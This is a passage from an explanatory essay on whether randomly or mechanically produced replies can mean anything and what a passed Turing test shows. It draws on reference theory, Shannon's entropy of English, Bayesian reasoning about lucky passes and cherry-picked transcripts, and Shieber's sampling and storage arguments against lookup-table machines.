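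These cases have become examples in a debate about language models. A language model is a program trained on text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. It writes by drawing from those probabilities, so its replies also depend partly on chance. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's sentences are more like ants' trails or a friend's messages.

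In one thought experiment, ants at a picnic leave a pattern in the sand that resembles the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke sends a text message with the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's, but the ants haven't said anything, true or false.

What Luke knows about Peano does not explain the difference. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read a single sentence, which wrongly credited Peano with the proof. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano would then be true of Gödel instead, and he could not tell the two men apart, but his message would still be about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers because of its natural history, the chain of uses that leads from Luke's speech community back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something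 false if they call an elm a beech, partly because they use the words for whatever trees experts use them for.

A language model might have learnt from the same sentence about Peano. It received only text, but people had already used that text to talk about Peano, so the model's lack of contact with the world does not by itself make its case like the ants'. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether its words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, which may require at least an unspoken intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether the model has this intention, as a child does and an ant doesn't. They also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

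Their distinction between a system and its words also matters for random responders. The character machine is in the same position as the ants, because no earlier use of "bridge" influenced the letters it printed. A machine that draws whole sentences from a stock is in a different position, because somebody wrote "The train leaves at nine" in ordinary English. Its words plausibly refer to trains even when the machine prints it in reply to a question about marriage. Whether or not the judge asked about trains, the reply can be about them without anyone having meant it as a reply.

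Part of the disagreement over the poem on the beach is also about what "word" means. Mandelkern and Linzen note that it can mean a string of symbols, whether or not it is meaningful, or only a meaningful string. Ants and waves can produce words in the first sense, but Knapp and Michaels used the term in the second.

The appeal to history fits awkwardly with Putnam's verdict on the machine that talks about apples. People who had seen apples presumably supplied its vocabulary, but Putnam did not think this was enough. Mandelkern and Linzen offer a case that counts against his verdict. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that he controls with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he has joined our speech community and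 can refer to Peano. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is human and wants to get out, so he has intentions that a language model may lack.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also argues for judging models by theories of how language gets its content, not by theories of how minds do. He applies Gareth Evans's account of the practices in which people use names and Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics, which ties a sign's meaning to the function it has acquired through past use. The wave's stanza would probably be meaningless by either standard, because no naming practice or past use helped produce it.

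*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a language model's outputs mean nothing, because its argument about intentions applies to models as well as to the random responder. The word "bank" has long been used for both riverbanks and moneylenders, so its history alone cannot settle which one a particular output is about. This is a bigger problem for the random responder than for a language model. A model that has been discussing fishing will tend to continue in a way that fits a riverbank, so something in the model favours one reading. It is still disputed whether this can substitute for an intention.

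*AI-generated podcasts* (2025) uses literary criticism to interpret podcasts that NotebookLM, a Google program that turns documents into spoken discussions, generated from an empty file. Asked to include a quotation, the program once offered only "xx". The paper cites Knapp and Michaels's statement that "marks produced by chance are not words at all but only resemble them", and admits that there is something absurd about interpreting such material. It replies that critics have long studied historical context, the text itself and readers' responses as well as authors' intentions, and that the first three remain when there is no intention. A lucky reply from the character machine still has a text and a reader, but no historical context shaped what it says.

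### Whether a transcript could show the difference

An accidental reply and an intended one can be identical character for character, so whatever distinguishes them must lie outside the transcript. For Grice, and for Knapp and Michaels, it is somebody's intention. Davidson looks for a thoughtful cause and, for the machine itself to mean something, a history of interacting with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen defend the view that it is a chain of earlier uses that helped produce the words. Only those who think conventions are enough for meaning can find it in the text of an accidental reply, and on their view the intended reply means exactly the same thing.

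The judge could then ask, "Do you mean the bridge or the road?" A person who had meant one of them could say which. If the person said "The bridge" and a random responder happened to print the same words, the two transcripts would still be identical. But the responder's answer would be a second lucky reply and could not reveal what the first one meant, because the first one had no meaning.

A transcript can still be good evidence of how it was produced. A judge who has ruled out luck has reason to believe that the replies depended on somebody's understanding, but the transcript does not show whether that understanding belongs to the conversation partner or to its builders.

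## How probable a lucky conversation is, and what a sensible one is evidence for

How easily a judge can rule out luck depends on what the random responder draws from. Shieber's phrase "astronomically small" fits his own machine, which types random characters, but a machine with a stock of vague sentences might pass a short conversation about one time in three. To compare the machines, suppose each gives ten replies and the judge has to accept all ten. The acceptance rates in these examples are only illustrations, since only experiments can show how often real people accept random replies.

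### Random characters

The character machine has 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space, and presses each with equal probability. Ten replies of 60 characters each make 600 characters, and there are 27⁶⁰⁰ (about 10⁸⁵⁹) strings of that length. All of them are equally likely, so the probability that the machine produces English is the number of English strings of that length divided by 27⁶⁰⁰.

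Nobody could list the English strings, but information theory lets us estimate how many there are. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among 27 equally likely keys carries about 4.75 bits, because 2 to the power 4.75 is about 27. A character of English carries much less, because the text before it often makes it easy to predict. After "q", for example, the next letter is nearly always "u". *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) explains that if each character carries *h* bits on average, there are about 2 to the power *hn* possible texts of *n* characters.

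Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated *h* with a guessing game. A person guesses each character of an unfamiliar passage in turn until they get it right. In one run of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 right at the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight. Shannon reasoned that a list of how many guesses each character took holds the same information as the passage, because the guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could reconstruct the passage from the list. The list is mostly 1s, so it carries little information. From how often each number of guesses occurred, Shannon calculated that a character carries roughly one bit (between 0.6 and 1.3) when the guesser knows the previous hundred or so characters.

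If English carries one bit of information per character, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 10¹⁸¹, English texts of 600 characters. Dividing by the 10⁸⁵⁹ possible strings of that length gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁷⁸ that the machine's ten replies are English at all.

Shannon had only one guesser, reportedly his wife. Ren and colleagues repeated his experiment online with 683 people, who made nearly 173,000 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They estimated 1.22 bits after extrapolating to an unlimited amount of preceding text. They also found that using too few predictions may make the estimate too low.

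Language models can now take the guesser's place. The lower the probability a model assigns to what comes next in a real text, the more bits are needed to encode it. Imperfect predictions add bits, so the result is an upper limit on *h*. Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *LLMZip*, obtained 0.71 bits per character on text from Wikipedia, which their model had probably seen in training, and 0.85 on a newly released book. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, tried a larger model on 925 stories from Reddit and got a result consistent with one bit per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models and found values within Shannon's limits at a hundred characters of context. The values kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so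 there may be no fixed figure for English, but a conversation of 600 characters is too short for this to matter much.

The character machine is extremely unlikely to produce 600 characters of English under any of these estimates. Shannon's lower limit gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵⁰ and his upper limit about 10⁻⁶²⁴. Even three bits per character, the highest result that Ren and colleagues report from earlier repeats of the guessing game, gives 10⁻³¹⁷. These probabilities are for English of any kind, such as part of a recipe. To pass by luck, the machine must produce answers to the judge's ten questions, which is less probable still.

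In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), Woodcock and Falletta imagined 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the present population, each pressing one key a second until the heat death of the universe, which they put 10¹⁰⁰ years away. The chimpanzees would type about 6 × 10¹¹² characters, enough for 10¹¹⁰ conversations of 600 characters. The probability that at least one of those conversations would be in English is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁸.

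Fixing each reply at 60 characters lowers the machine's chance of passing. If it had a 28th key that ended the reply, and the judge asked only questions to which either "yes" or "no" would be a sensible answer, it would type exactly "yes" or "no" about once in 21,000 replies. The probability of its doing so ten times in a row is about 10⁻⁴³, which is still too low to expect in practice but far higher than the probability of typing 600 characters of English. A character machine that passed would therefore most likely have given very short replies.

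### Whole sentences

Suppose the machine draws whole sentences from a stock, and the judge accepts each reply 30 per cent of the time. If each acceptance is independent of the others, the probability of ten in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the stock consists of vague remarks such as "That depends on what you mean" and the judge accepts each of those 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Tripling the acceptance rate makes ten acceptances in a row about 59,000 times more probable.

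In practice, the judge's decisions to accept each reply would not be quite independent. A judge who has just read one odd reply may examine the next more strictly. The machine may also repeat itself, and a judge could well object to reading "Not as far as I know" twice. If the machine has a stock of 100 sentences, the probability that ten draws include at least one repeat is about 37 per cent.

When judges differ, calculating from their average acceptance rate can greatly underestimate the chance of a lucky pass. Suppose half of them accept 50 per cent of the machine's replies and the other half accept 10 per cent, for an average of 30. The lenient judges pass it about once in a thousand conversations, and the strict ones almost never. Overall, it passes about 490 times in a million, compared with 6 if every judge accepted 30 per cent.

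### Yes or no

When a machine chooses between "yes" and "no" by tossing a coin, the probability that its answers seem sensible depends mostly on the questions. If the judge asks ten questions and knows the right answer to each, the machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If the judge knows only three of the answers and would accept either reply to the other seven, the machine has a 1 in 8 chance of satisfying the judge.

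A judge who asks for advice may not know any of the answers and can usually think of a reason for whichever one the machine gives, as in the exchange about selling the car. The main risk is that the machine will contradict itself, for instance by answering yes to both "Should I move to the coast?" and "Should I stay where I am?" Even then, the judge might reconcile the two answers by taking them as a suggestion to get a second home.

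If such a judge accepts 99 per cent of the answers, the machine passes ten questions about 90 per cent of the time, so passing takes little luck.

### What a pass is evidence for

The probability of a lucky pass, which may be low, differs from the probability that a conversation which has passed was lucky. People easily confuse such probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. About 57 per cent of those who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of people that age died. To get from one figure to the other, we also need to know what share of the population died and what share was 75 or older.

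Bayes' rule makes the conversion. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For a positive medical test, it is the rate of positive results among people with the disease divided by the rate among people without it. For the judge, it is the probability that a system that understands would pass divided by the probability that a random responder would. A hypothesis's *prior* is its probability before the evidence comes in.

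Suppose a system that understands passes 80 per cent of the time, since it may misread a question or meet an unreasonable judge. Suppose also that the prior probability of understanding is 1 per cent and that every other system answers at random. Among 100,000 hidden partners, we would then expect 1,000 to understand and 99,000 to answer at random. About 800 of the 1,000 that understand will pass.

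If the 99,000 random responders draw from a vague stock, about 34,500 of them will pass too. A pass therefore raises the probability that a partner understands anything only from 1 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. If the responders draw from the ordinary stock, with its 30 per cent acceptance rate, we should expect fewer than one to pass, and a pass raises the probability to about 99.9 per cent. The judge sees a pass in both cases, but its likelihood ratio is about 2.3 with the vague stock and about 135,000 with the ordinary one.

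With the coin-tossing machine and the uncritical judge, a pass can even be slight evidence against understanding. The machine passes 90 per cent of the time and the system that understands only 80 per cent, so a pass lowers the probability of understanding from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair, because a system that understands would probably also do better if it only had to say yes or no. If both passed equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence either way.

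The prior of 1 per cent is as much an assumption as the acceptance rates. Someone who started at 50 per cent would reach about 70 per cent after a pass against the vague stock. According to the encyclopedia, people with different priors can still agree on how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence, so they can see where they disagree. The prior hardly matters against the character machine, because a likelihood ratio of about 10⁶⁷⁸ would overwhelm any serious doubt. Davidson was therefore right to dismiss that sort of accident in a sentence.

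To rule out luck, a judge has to rule out the random responder most likely to succeed, and a judge usually doesn't know what kind of random responder might be on the other end. Suppose that 98,000 of the 100,000 partners draw from the ordinary stock, 1,000 draw from the vague one and 1,000 understand. About 800 of the partners that understand will pass, along with about 350 of the vague responders and perhaps one of the rest. The probability that a partner that passes understands is then about 70 per cent. Without the vague responders, who are only 1 per cent of the partners, it would be about 99.9 per cent.

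The judge can partly tell from the replies whether they came from chance. A machine choosing at random from a stock of vague remarks would produce ten replies that suit almost any question, but it would be very unlikely to name the judge's home town correctly. Specific replies to unexpected questions are therefore much stronger evidence against chance than the fact that the judge was satisfied, which leaves out most of what the transcript contains.

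### A rival that does not rely on luck

So far we have considered only chance as an alternative to understanding, which makes a pass seem like stronger evidence of understanding than it is. Suppose we add an imitator, a program built to handle the questions judges usually ask. It would fail on other questions, so it lacks conversational capacity, but it passes an ordinary conversation 80 per cent of the time, as does the system that understands. We can assume a prior of 10 per cent for the imitator, keep the prior for understanding at 1 per cent, and assign the remaining 89 per cent to responders with the ordinary stock.

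| Hidden partner | Number in 100,000 | Expected passes | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands | 1,000 | 800 | about 9% |
| Imitator | 10,000 | 8,000 | about 91% |
| Ordinary-stock responder | 89,000 | fewer than 1 | about 0.006% |

The pass rules out chance as thoroughly as before, but the probability of understanding is about 9 per cent, not 99.9. Ruling out the random responders makes both understanding and imitation more probable, and imitation remains ten times as probable as understanding, as it was before the conversation. A judge who concludes that the machine must understand because its answers can't be luck has overlooked the possibility that it is an imitator.

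The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. It gives a cautious version of Sherlock Holmes's rule about eliminating the impossible: if rigorous evidence makes all the credible alternatives highly unlikely compared with the remaining hypothesis, that hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it was at first. A judge who has ruled out only luck has not met this condition, because another credible alternative remains.

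More conversations of the same kind would not help. As long as the imitator passes exactly as often as the system that understands, each further pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so the probability of understanding can never rise above one in eleven. The judge needs a question that the two systems would answer differently. Suppose a system that understands would reply sensibly to some unusual question 90 per cent of the time, and the imitator only 10 per cent. One sensible reply would raise the probability of understanding from 9 per cent to about 47, and a sensible reply to a second, equally good question would raise it to about 89.

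The number of imitators depends on what a person means by understanding. If understanding takes more than conversational capacity, the lookup-table machine is an imitator too, and no question that fits within its time limit would expose it. The hypothesis that a machine understands and the hypothesis that it is a lookup table then predict the same replies, so a person's verdict depends entirely on their priors. This supports Shieber's doubt that anyone could rank the two hypotheses fairly.

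### Published transcripts

Readers often see a conversation only because somebody thought it was worth showing. If a machine with the ordinary stock holds a million conversations, about six will pass by luck. If someone publishes one of those six without mentioning the rest, the transcript is genuine but worthless as evidence.

Woodcock and Falletta calculate that a single chimpanzee, typing at random on 30 keys for its whole working life, has about a 5 per cent chance of producing the word "bananas". If all 200,000 chimpanzees type, at least one of them is almost certain to produce it. Someone who saw only the successful page might think the chimpanzee had typed the word on purpose.

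Bayes' rule can account for this if readers know the number of attempts. The evidence is then that at least one of those conversations was good enough to publish. In the table below, the prior for understanding is again 1 per cent, and the only alternative is a responder with the ordinary stock. A system that understands would almost certainly produce at least one good transcript in a thousand attempts.

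| Conversations held | Chance that the responder passes at least once | Probability of understanding, given one good transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the transcript is no evidence of understanding, because a good one would have appeared whether or not the machine understood anything. A reader who does not know which row applies cannot tell whether the transcript is nearly conclusive or worthless.

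This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A hundred thousand people might each talk to a machine once, and only the one who got an astonishing conversation would post it. That person made a single attempt and may be sincerely impressed, but readers saw the conversation because it was the best of a hundred thousand.

Editing a conversation weakens it as evidence even more than choosing among whole conversations does. The machine with the ordinary stock needs about 170,000 conversations, on average, to produce ten acceptable replies in a row. If an editor can cut each exchange that fails, it needs only about 33 exchanges to produce ten good ones, provided that later questions don't refer back to what was removed. Asking the machine to retry each reply until it gives a good one has the same effect.

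The character machine is the exception. At a probability of 10⁻⁶⁷⁸, a sensible transcript would not appear in any number of attempts that anyone could make, so a long and sensible one rules out random typing, however many conversations the publisher discarded. For the other machines, the publisher can avoid the problem by committing in advance to publish the next conversation in full, whatever happens in it.

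## Whether repeated questioning can establish a general ability

A judge who wants to know whether a machine can reply sensibly in general has to hold many conversations with it, and then decide what they show about how it would answer questions nobody asked. One conversation is not enough, even if somebody promised beforehand to publish it in full and did so.

### Moor and Stalker on what a pass supports

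Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, defended Turing's test as a source of inductive evidence. Someone who draws many marbles from a jar and finds them all red may conclude that the rest are red too. Similarly, a judge who has had many sensible conversations with a machine may conclude that it has conversational capacity. But Shieber points out that this is not yet a conclusion about intelligence. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, the judge also needs the premise that anything with this capacity is intelligent. Block disputes that premise, and further conversations do nothing to support it.

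According to Shieber, Stalker replied to Moor in 1978 by appealing to the best explanation. Stalker called the evidence explanatory rather than inductive. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is choosing the best explanation of the rash, and a judge who infers intelligence from a conversation is doing much the same. Moor answered that year, in effect, that intelligence explained the machine's success at least as well as Stalker's computational procedure did.

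These two explanations may not compete. A calculator adds by following a procedure, and describing that procedure is no reason to deny that it adds. Stalker's explanation excludes intelligence only if nothing that follows a computational procedure can be intelligent, which is the point in dispute. Shieber notes that people who already accept an argument against machine intelligence, such as Searle's, will not change their minds however many tests a machine passes.

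In 2001, Moor still defended the test as an inductive test, not a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he seems to treat a rigorous test as a single event. It suggests that confidence should rise or fall by degrees, depending on the number and length of sessions and the skill of the judges and human players. Judges could also give probabilities instead of verdicts. The encyclopedia adds that Turing never explained how much confidence a given level of success should produce. Shieber attempts to calculate this in his proposal.

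### A proof made of repeated questions

The proposal borrows the idea of an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced to computer science in 1985. A checker repeatedly asks a prover random questions that the prover can't predict, and accepts the claim if the answers keep turning out right, with a small, calculable chance of error. In an ordinary proof, the checker just reads an argument that the prover hands over.

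Shieber illustrates this with two graphs. A graph here is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if rearranging the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, four points in a chain and four points in a star, with one in the middle joined to each of the other three, both have three lines. They are different graphs because only the star has a point with three lines. The difference is easy to see with four points, but with thousands the checker may have no practical way to find out whether two graphs are the same.

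Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are different. They proceed as follows.

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker makes a copy of it with the points shuffled, and sends the copy to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the copy came from.
4. The checker compares this answer with the coin.

If the graphs are different, a prover who can compare them will be right every time. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so any prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The checker therefore repeats the procedure with a new coin toss and a new shuffle. A guessing prover has a 1 in 2*ᵏ* chance of passing *k* rounds, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

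A prover that can't tell different graphs apart also has to guess. If it answers by tossing a coin, it is a random responder with two possible replies, and it survives *k* rounds with the same probability. A long run of right answers is therefore strong evidence both that the graphs differ and that the prover can tell which is which. The checker can mark the answers without comparing the graphs because its own coin toss determines the right answer in each round, whereas a judge of conversation has no predetermined answers to mark against.

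Shieber uses interactive proof as an analogy and does not claim that Turing's test is one in the mathematical sense. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Bradford and Wollowski, 1994) had already attempted a mathematical version. Shieber reports that Bradford and Wollowski treat the judge as the prover and the hidden players as the checkers, and he finds it unclear what their result shows because their assumptions are so strong.

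### From a sample to an ability

The graph procedure establishes a single fact, whereas conversational capacity covers everything a judge might ask. Shieber extends the argument to this general capacity by comparing the test to a dartboard that is black except for one red region. If someone throws four darts at random and three land in the red, the red region might still cover less than half the board. If seventy-five out of a hundred land there, the region is much less likely to be that small. The throws are evidence about the whole board, including the parts they didn't hit, because each dart could have landed anywhere.

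He replaces the board with all the sequences of remarks a judge could make, and the red region with the sequences to which the machine would reply sensibly. He does not require sensible replies to every sequence, because people also misunderstand questions sometimes. For the sake of argument, he counts a machine as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all the sequences. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and accepts the machine if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them.

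A false positive occurs when a machine below the one-half mark happens to score above three quarters. To limit its probability, Shieber uses a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability that the average of many independent trials will be far from its expected value. If *a* is the fraction that defines the capacity and *b* is the pass mark, the probability of a false positive is less than

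*e*^(−*ck*), where *c* = (*b* − *a*)² / 2(1 − *a*).

If *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 3/4, then *c* is 1/16 and the limit is *e*^(−*k*/16). The table compares this limit with the exact probability that a machine with sensible replies to half of all sequences would score above 3/4. A machine with sensible replies to fewer than half would be less likely to score that high.

| Sequences drawn | Upper limit from the formula | Exact probability at one half |
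|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 11 million |
| 300 | about 1 in 1.4 × 10⁸ | about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ | about 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁸ |

Shieber gives the same limits for 100 and 1,000 sequences, but for 300 he prints 1 in 10¹⁰, which his formula reaches only at about 370. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), an earlier summary of the argument, gives the same figure. He remarks that at this rate, testing as many subjects as there are human beings should produce no false positives. The corrected limit would allow nearly fifty false positives among the roughly 6.6 billion people alive in 2007. The mistake does not weaken his argument, because the formula is very cautious and the exact probability is far below the figure he printed.

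The result is compatible with the proof by Maguire and colleagues that every judge is wrong about some box. They construct the misleading box after working out which questions the judge will ask. If the judge instead draws the questions at random once the box is finished, nobody can confine its mistakes to questions the judge won't ask. The judge will then almost certainly catch a box that is wrong about most numbers, but will probably miss one that is wrong about a single number, which Shieber's definition allows for.

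Shieber sometimes infers from a small false-positive rate that a machine which passed is unlikely to lack the capacity. That inference needs Bayes' rule. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 machines have the capacity and all of them pass. If the other 99,000 pass at the highest rate the formula allows for 100 sequences, about 190 of them pass, and the probability that a machine which passed has the capacity is about 84 per cent. With 300 sequences, the expected number of false positives is below 0.001, and the difference between the false-positive rate and the probability that a machine which passed lacks the capacity hardly matters unless the capacity is extremely rare.

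### What the calculation assumes

The hardest condition to meet is that the judge draws sequences of remarks uniformly, so that each has the same chance of being chosen. Shieber allows that there may be infinitely many sequences, but no one can draw uniformly from an infinite list. Limiting their length would make the list finite, but if it included every string of characters up to that limit, nearly all the strings would be gibberish. A machine that always printed "Sorry, I don't understand" would then reply sensibly to almost everything on the list and pass easily.

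The judge could draw at random from all meaningful English sentences, but "Where did you grow up?" would then be no more likely than any of the countless strange sentences of the same length. It would be more natural to draw each question about as often as people ask it. The result would then apply to common questions, and an imitator built to handle those would pass. If "half of all questions" meant half of the questions people tend to ask, the imitator would even have the general capacity by this definition. Repeating the test makes an unlucky draw less likely to mislead the judge, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of which questions to draw from.

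The draws also have to be independent. Shieber counts a whole sequence as one draw, so the remarks within it can depend on one another. But if the judge fixes all of them beforehand, none can be a real follow-up, such as "What did you mean by that?" If the judge makes up questions during the conversation, they are no longer guaranteed to be random. Shieber says in a note that judges who base later tests on the results of earlier ones could, in theory, make far fewer errors. That seems right if the judge is looking for weaknesses, but a polite judge who kept to subjects the machine handled well could make more errors.

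Running several tests at once can make them worthless as evidence. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two simultaneous tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge has a sensible conversation with the other but credits it to the program. He compares this to the "mafia fraud", in which an impostor defeats an identity check by passing each challenge to the real person and returning that person's answers. Neither pass, nor the two together, is evidence that the program could reply to anything by itself.

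The judge must also mark the conversations correctly. Suppose a machine replies sensibly to only 40 per cent of the sequences, and the judge mistakenly accepts 60 per cent of its failures. The judge will then accept 76 per cent of the conversations, just over the pass mark. Holding more conversations makes the machine nearly certain to pass despite lacking the capacity, because its score settles closer to 76 per cent. If "sensible" just means whatever this judge accepts, the judge cannot make a mistake, but the test then measures only the machine's ability to satisfy this judge.

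Whether a random responder meets the threshold of one half also depends on the length of the conversations. With the vague stock and its 90 per cent acceptance rate, it gets through ten replies about 35 per cent of the time, well below one half. If each conversation has only two replies, it gets through 81 per cent of them, so it has the general capacity by definition and will usually pass the test. A coin-tossing adviser whose judge accepts 99 per cent of its answers would stay above one half until conversations reached about seventy answers. Repeated tests can detect a machine that types random characters, as Shieber says, but they may not detect every random responder.

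Raising the threshold would help, but it would make the test much longer. Shieber considers setting it at 80 per cent, and accepts that some intelligent people might score only 85. The pass mark must lie between the two. At 82.5 per cent, the formula becomes *e*^(−*k*/640), so the judge needs about 4,000 conversations, instead of 100, to bring the limit down to 1 in 500. At five minutes each, 100 conversations take a little over eight hours, and 4,000 take two weeks without a break. Shieber is right that moving the threshold changes only the number of samples, but whether anyone could run the test depends on that number.

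Someone who reads the transcripts afterwards has weaker evidence than the judge. In the graph procedure, the checker could write a perfect record alone, since the checker already knows every right answer. Similarly, a judge who keeps to topics a program handles well can produce a transcript that looks like a demanding test. Shieber calls this the "cooked demo" and thinks the only way to be sure a demonstration is honest is to ask the questions oneself. A reviewer objected that readers of scientific papers are in the same position. Shieber answered that those readers rely on a publishing system in which wrong results tend not to replicate.

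### No room for the table

The sampling argument is about luck, so it doesn't apply to the lookup-table machine, which would reply sensibly to whatever the judge asked within its time limit. Shieber makes a second argument against that machine, that the universe is too small to hold the table.

The table needs a separate entry for everything the judge might say, so each additional bit of information in the judge's remarks doubles the number of entries. Passing a few hundred tests would not prove that a machine had a table that large, because a machine that knew the questions beforehand could store just those replies. The storage argument therefore depends on the sampling argument. If the questions are random and the machine keeps passing, it probably has replies to at least half of all the questions it could get. A table with half the entries is as large as a full table for remarks one bit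 shorter. Even a table with replies to only one sequence in a million is as large as a full table for remarks about twenty bits, or four words of English, shorter.

Shieber estimates how much the universe could store by dividing it into the smallest regions that could physically hold a bit, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. That allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2 to the power 670, no table can cover more than about 670 bits of questions. At one bit per character, that is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say, though the machine's replies might make the whole conversation a little longer.

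The estimate hardly depends on how much the universe can store. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, put the original limit at 37 seconds and found that a universe ten times older would add less than a second. Allowing for signal travel time reduced the limit to 27 seconds, because a reply stored billions of light years away could not arrive during the test. A table within a mile of the judge, with a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could cover a test of less than six seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds at most, which he says is too short to count as a Turing Test.

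Block anticipated this kind of objection. He suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the whole table could fit into something the size of a human head. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out. According to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. This answers Block's suggestion about the actual universe, but not his main argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. Shieber accepts that possibility and claims only that no real judge will encounter such a machine.

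Repeated tests might expose a lookup table even if its storage were unlimited. McDermott notes that the thought experiment needs judges who can't compare notes, or they might notice that their replies all came from one table. Two judges who made the same remarks would get the same replies, unless the machine chose among several. People are less consistent, although an intelligent program might not be.

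The more serious gap is that a machine can be much smaller than the table and still not understand anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that physical limits exclude the table, but objects that they do not exclude every other way of merely simulating intelligence. For example, a program could store general rules that each produce replies to many questions, and need very little space. Shieber's argument would show that such a program was not a lookup table. To show that it was intelligent, he would also have to prove that any machine with conversational capacity and a reasonable amount of storage is intelligent, and he does not.

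His paper tries only to defeat Block's objection to Turing's test, and he says that some other argument against the test might still succeed. He sets aside Searle's view that no system which merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent, because he finds it too vague to argue against. Even if his whole argument is right, someone who agrees with Searle can accept that a machine has conversational capacity and has not memorised its replies, and still deny that it understands anything.

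### Testable but not decidable

Maguire and colleagues say that intelligence is testable but not decidable, meaning that a finite series of questions can justify high confidence about whether a machine is intelligent, but not certainty. They think Turing conjectured that intelligence is testable in this sense. Shieber's sampling argument illustrates the distinction, since it shows how much risk of error remains without ever reaching certainty.

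However, they want examiners to choose questions cleverly rather than at random, so that full mastery of the subject is the only easy way to pass. The questions should be hard to predict and come from many parts of the subject. No single technique should be enough to answer all of them, and later answers should build on earlier ones. Such a test is more likely to catch an imitator than commonly asked questions are, but examiners can no longer simply calculate the probability of a false positive. They would first need to know how easily something that lacks understanding could answer the questions.

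Maguire and colleagues accept that this is hard to know. Chess once looked like a demanding test of machine intelligence, and its limitations became clear only after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They conclude that "tests must themselves be tested", and that even then no one can decide conclusively whether a test is reliable. They also expect tests with untrained judges to favour programs that exploit weaknesses in human psychology.

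Confidence may not keep rising as a test goes on. A two-hour examination may reveal a student's ability clearly, but a third hour might add little. Maguire and colleagues connect this with the unsolved mathematical problem of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For example, a proposed route that visits every point in a network exactly once is quick to check, but no known method always finds such a route quickly. If such problems are really hard, an examiner could set questions that are easy to mark but hard to answer. Proving that they are hard would still not show that a machine that solved them understood anything, or that ordinary conversation contains such questions.

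## Experiments in which people were given random answers

The acceptance rates used earlier were assumptions, but researchers have tried random answers on real people. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave students a random "yes" or "no" when they asked for advice about their own lives. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford sent other psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with a program that printed a paranoid patient's remarks at random. In both cases, people often thought the replies came from someone who had heard the question, even though the random choices were not unusually lucky.

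*Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reports that Garfinkel began these studies in 1946, while teaching for a few months at Georgia Tech. His participants did not treat the answers as random. He kept returning to the design over the next two decades. The fullest account is in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), which he wrote for a sociology congress in 1959. He presented the results again in the third chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ethnomethodology was his name for the study of how people in everyday life decide what makes sense and what counts as a fact.

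### The counselling experiment

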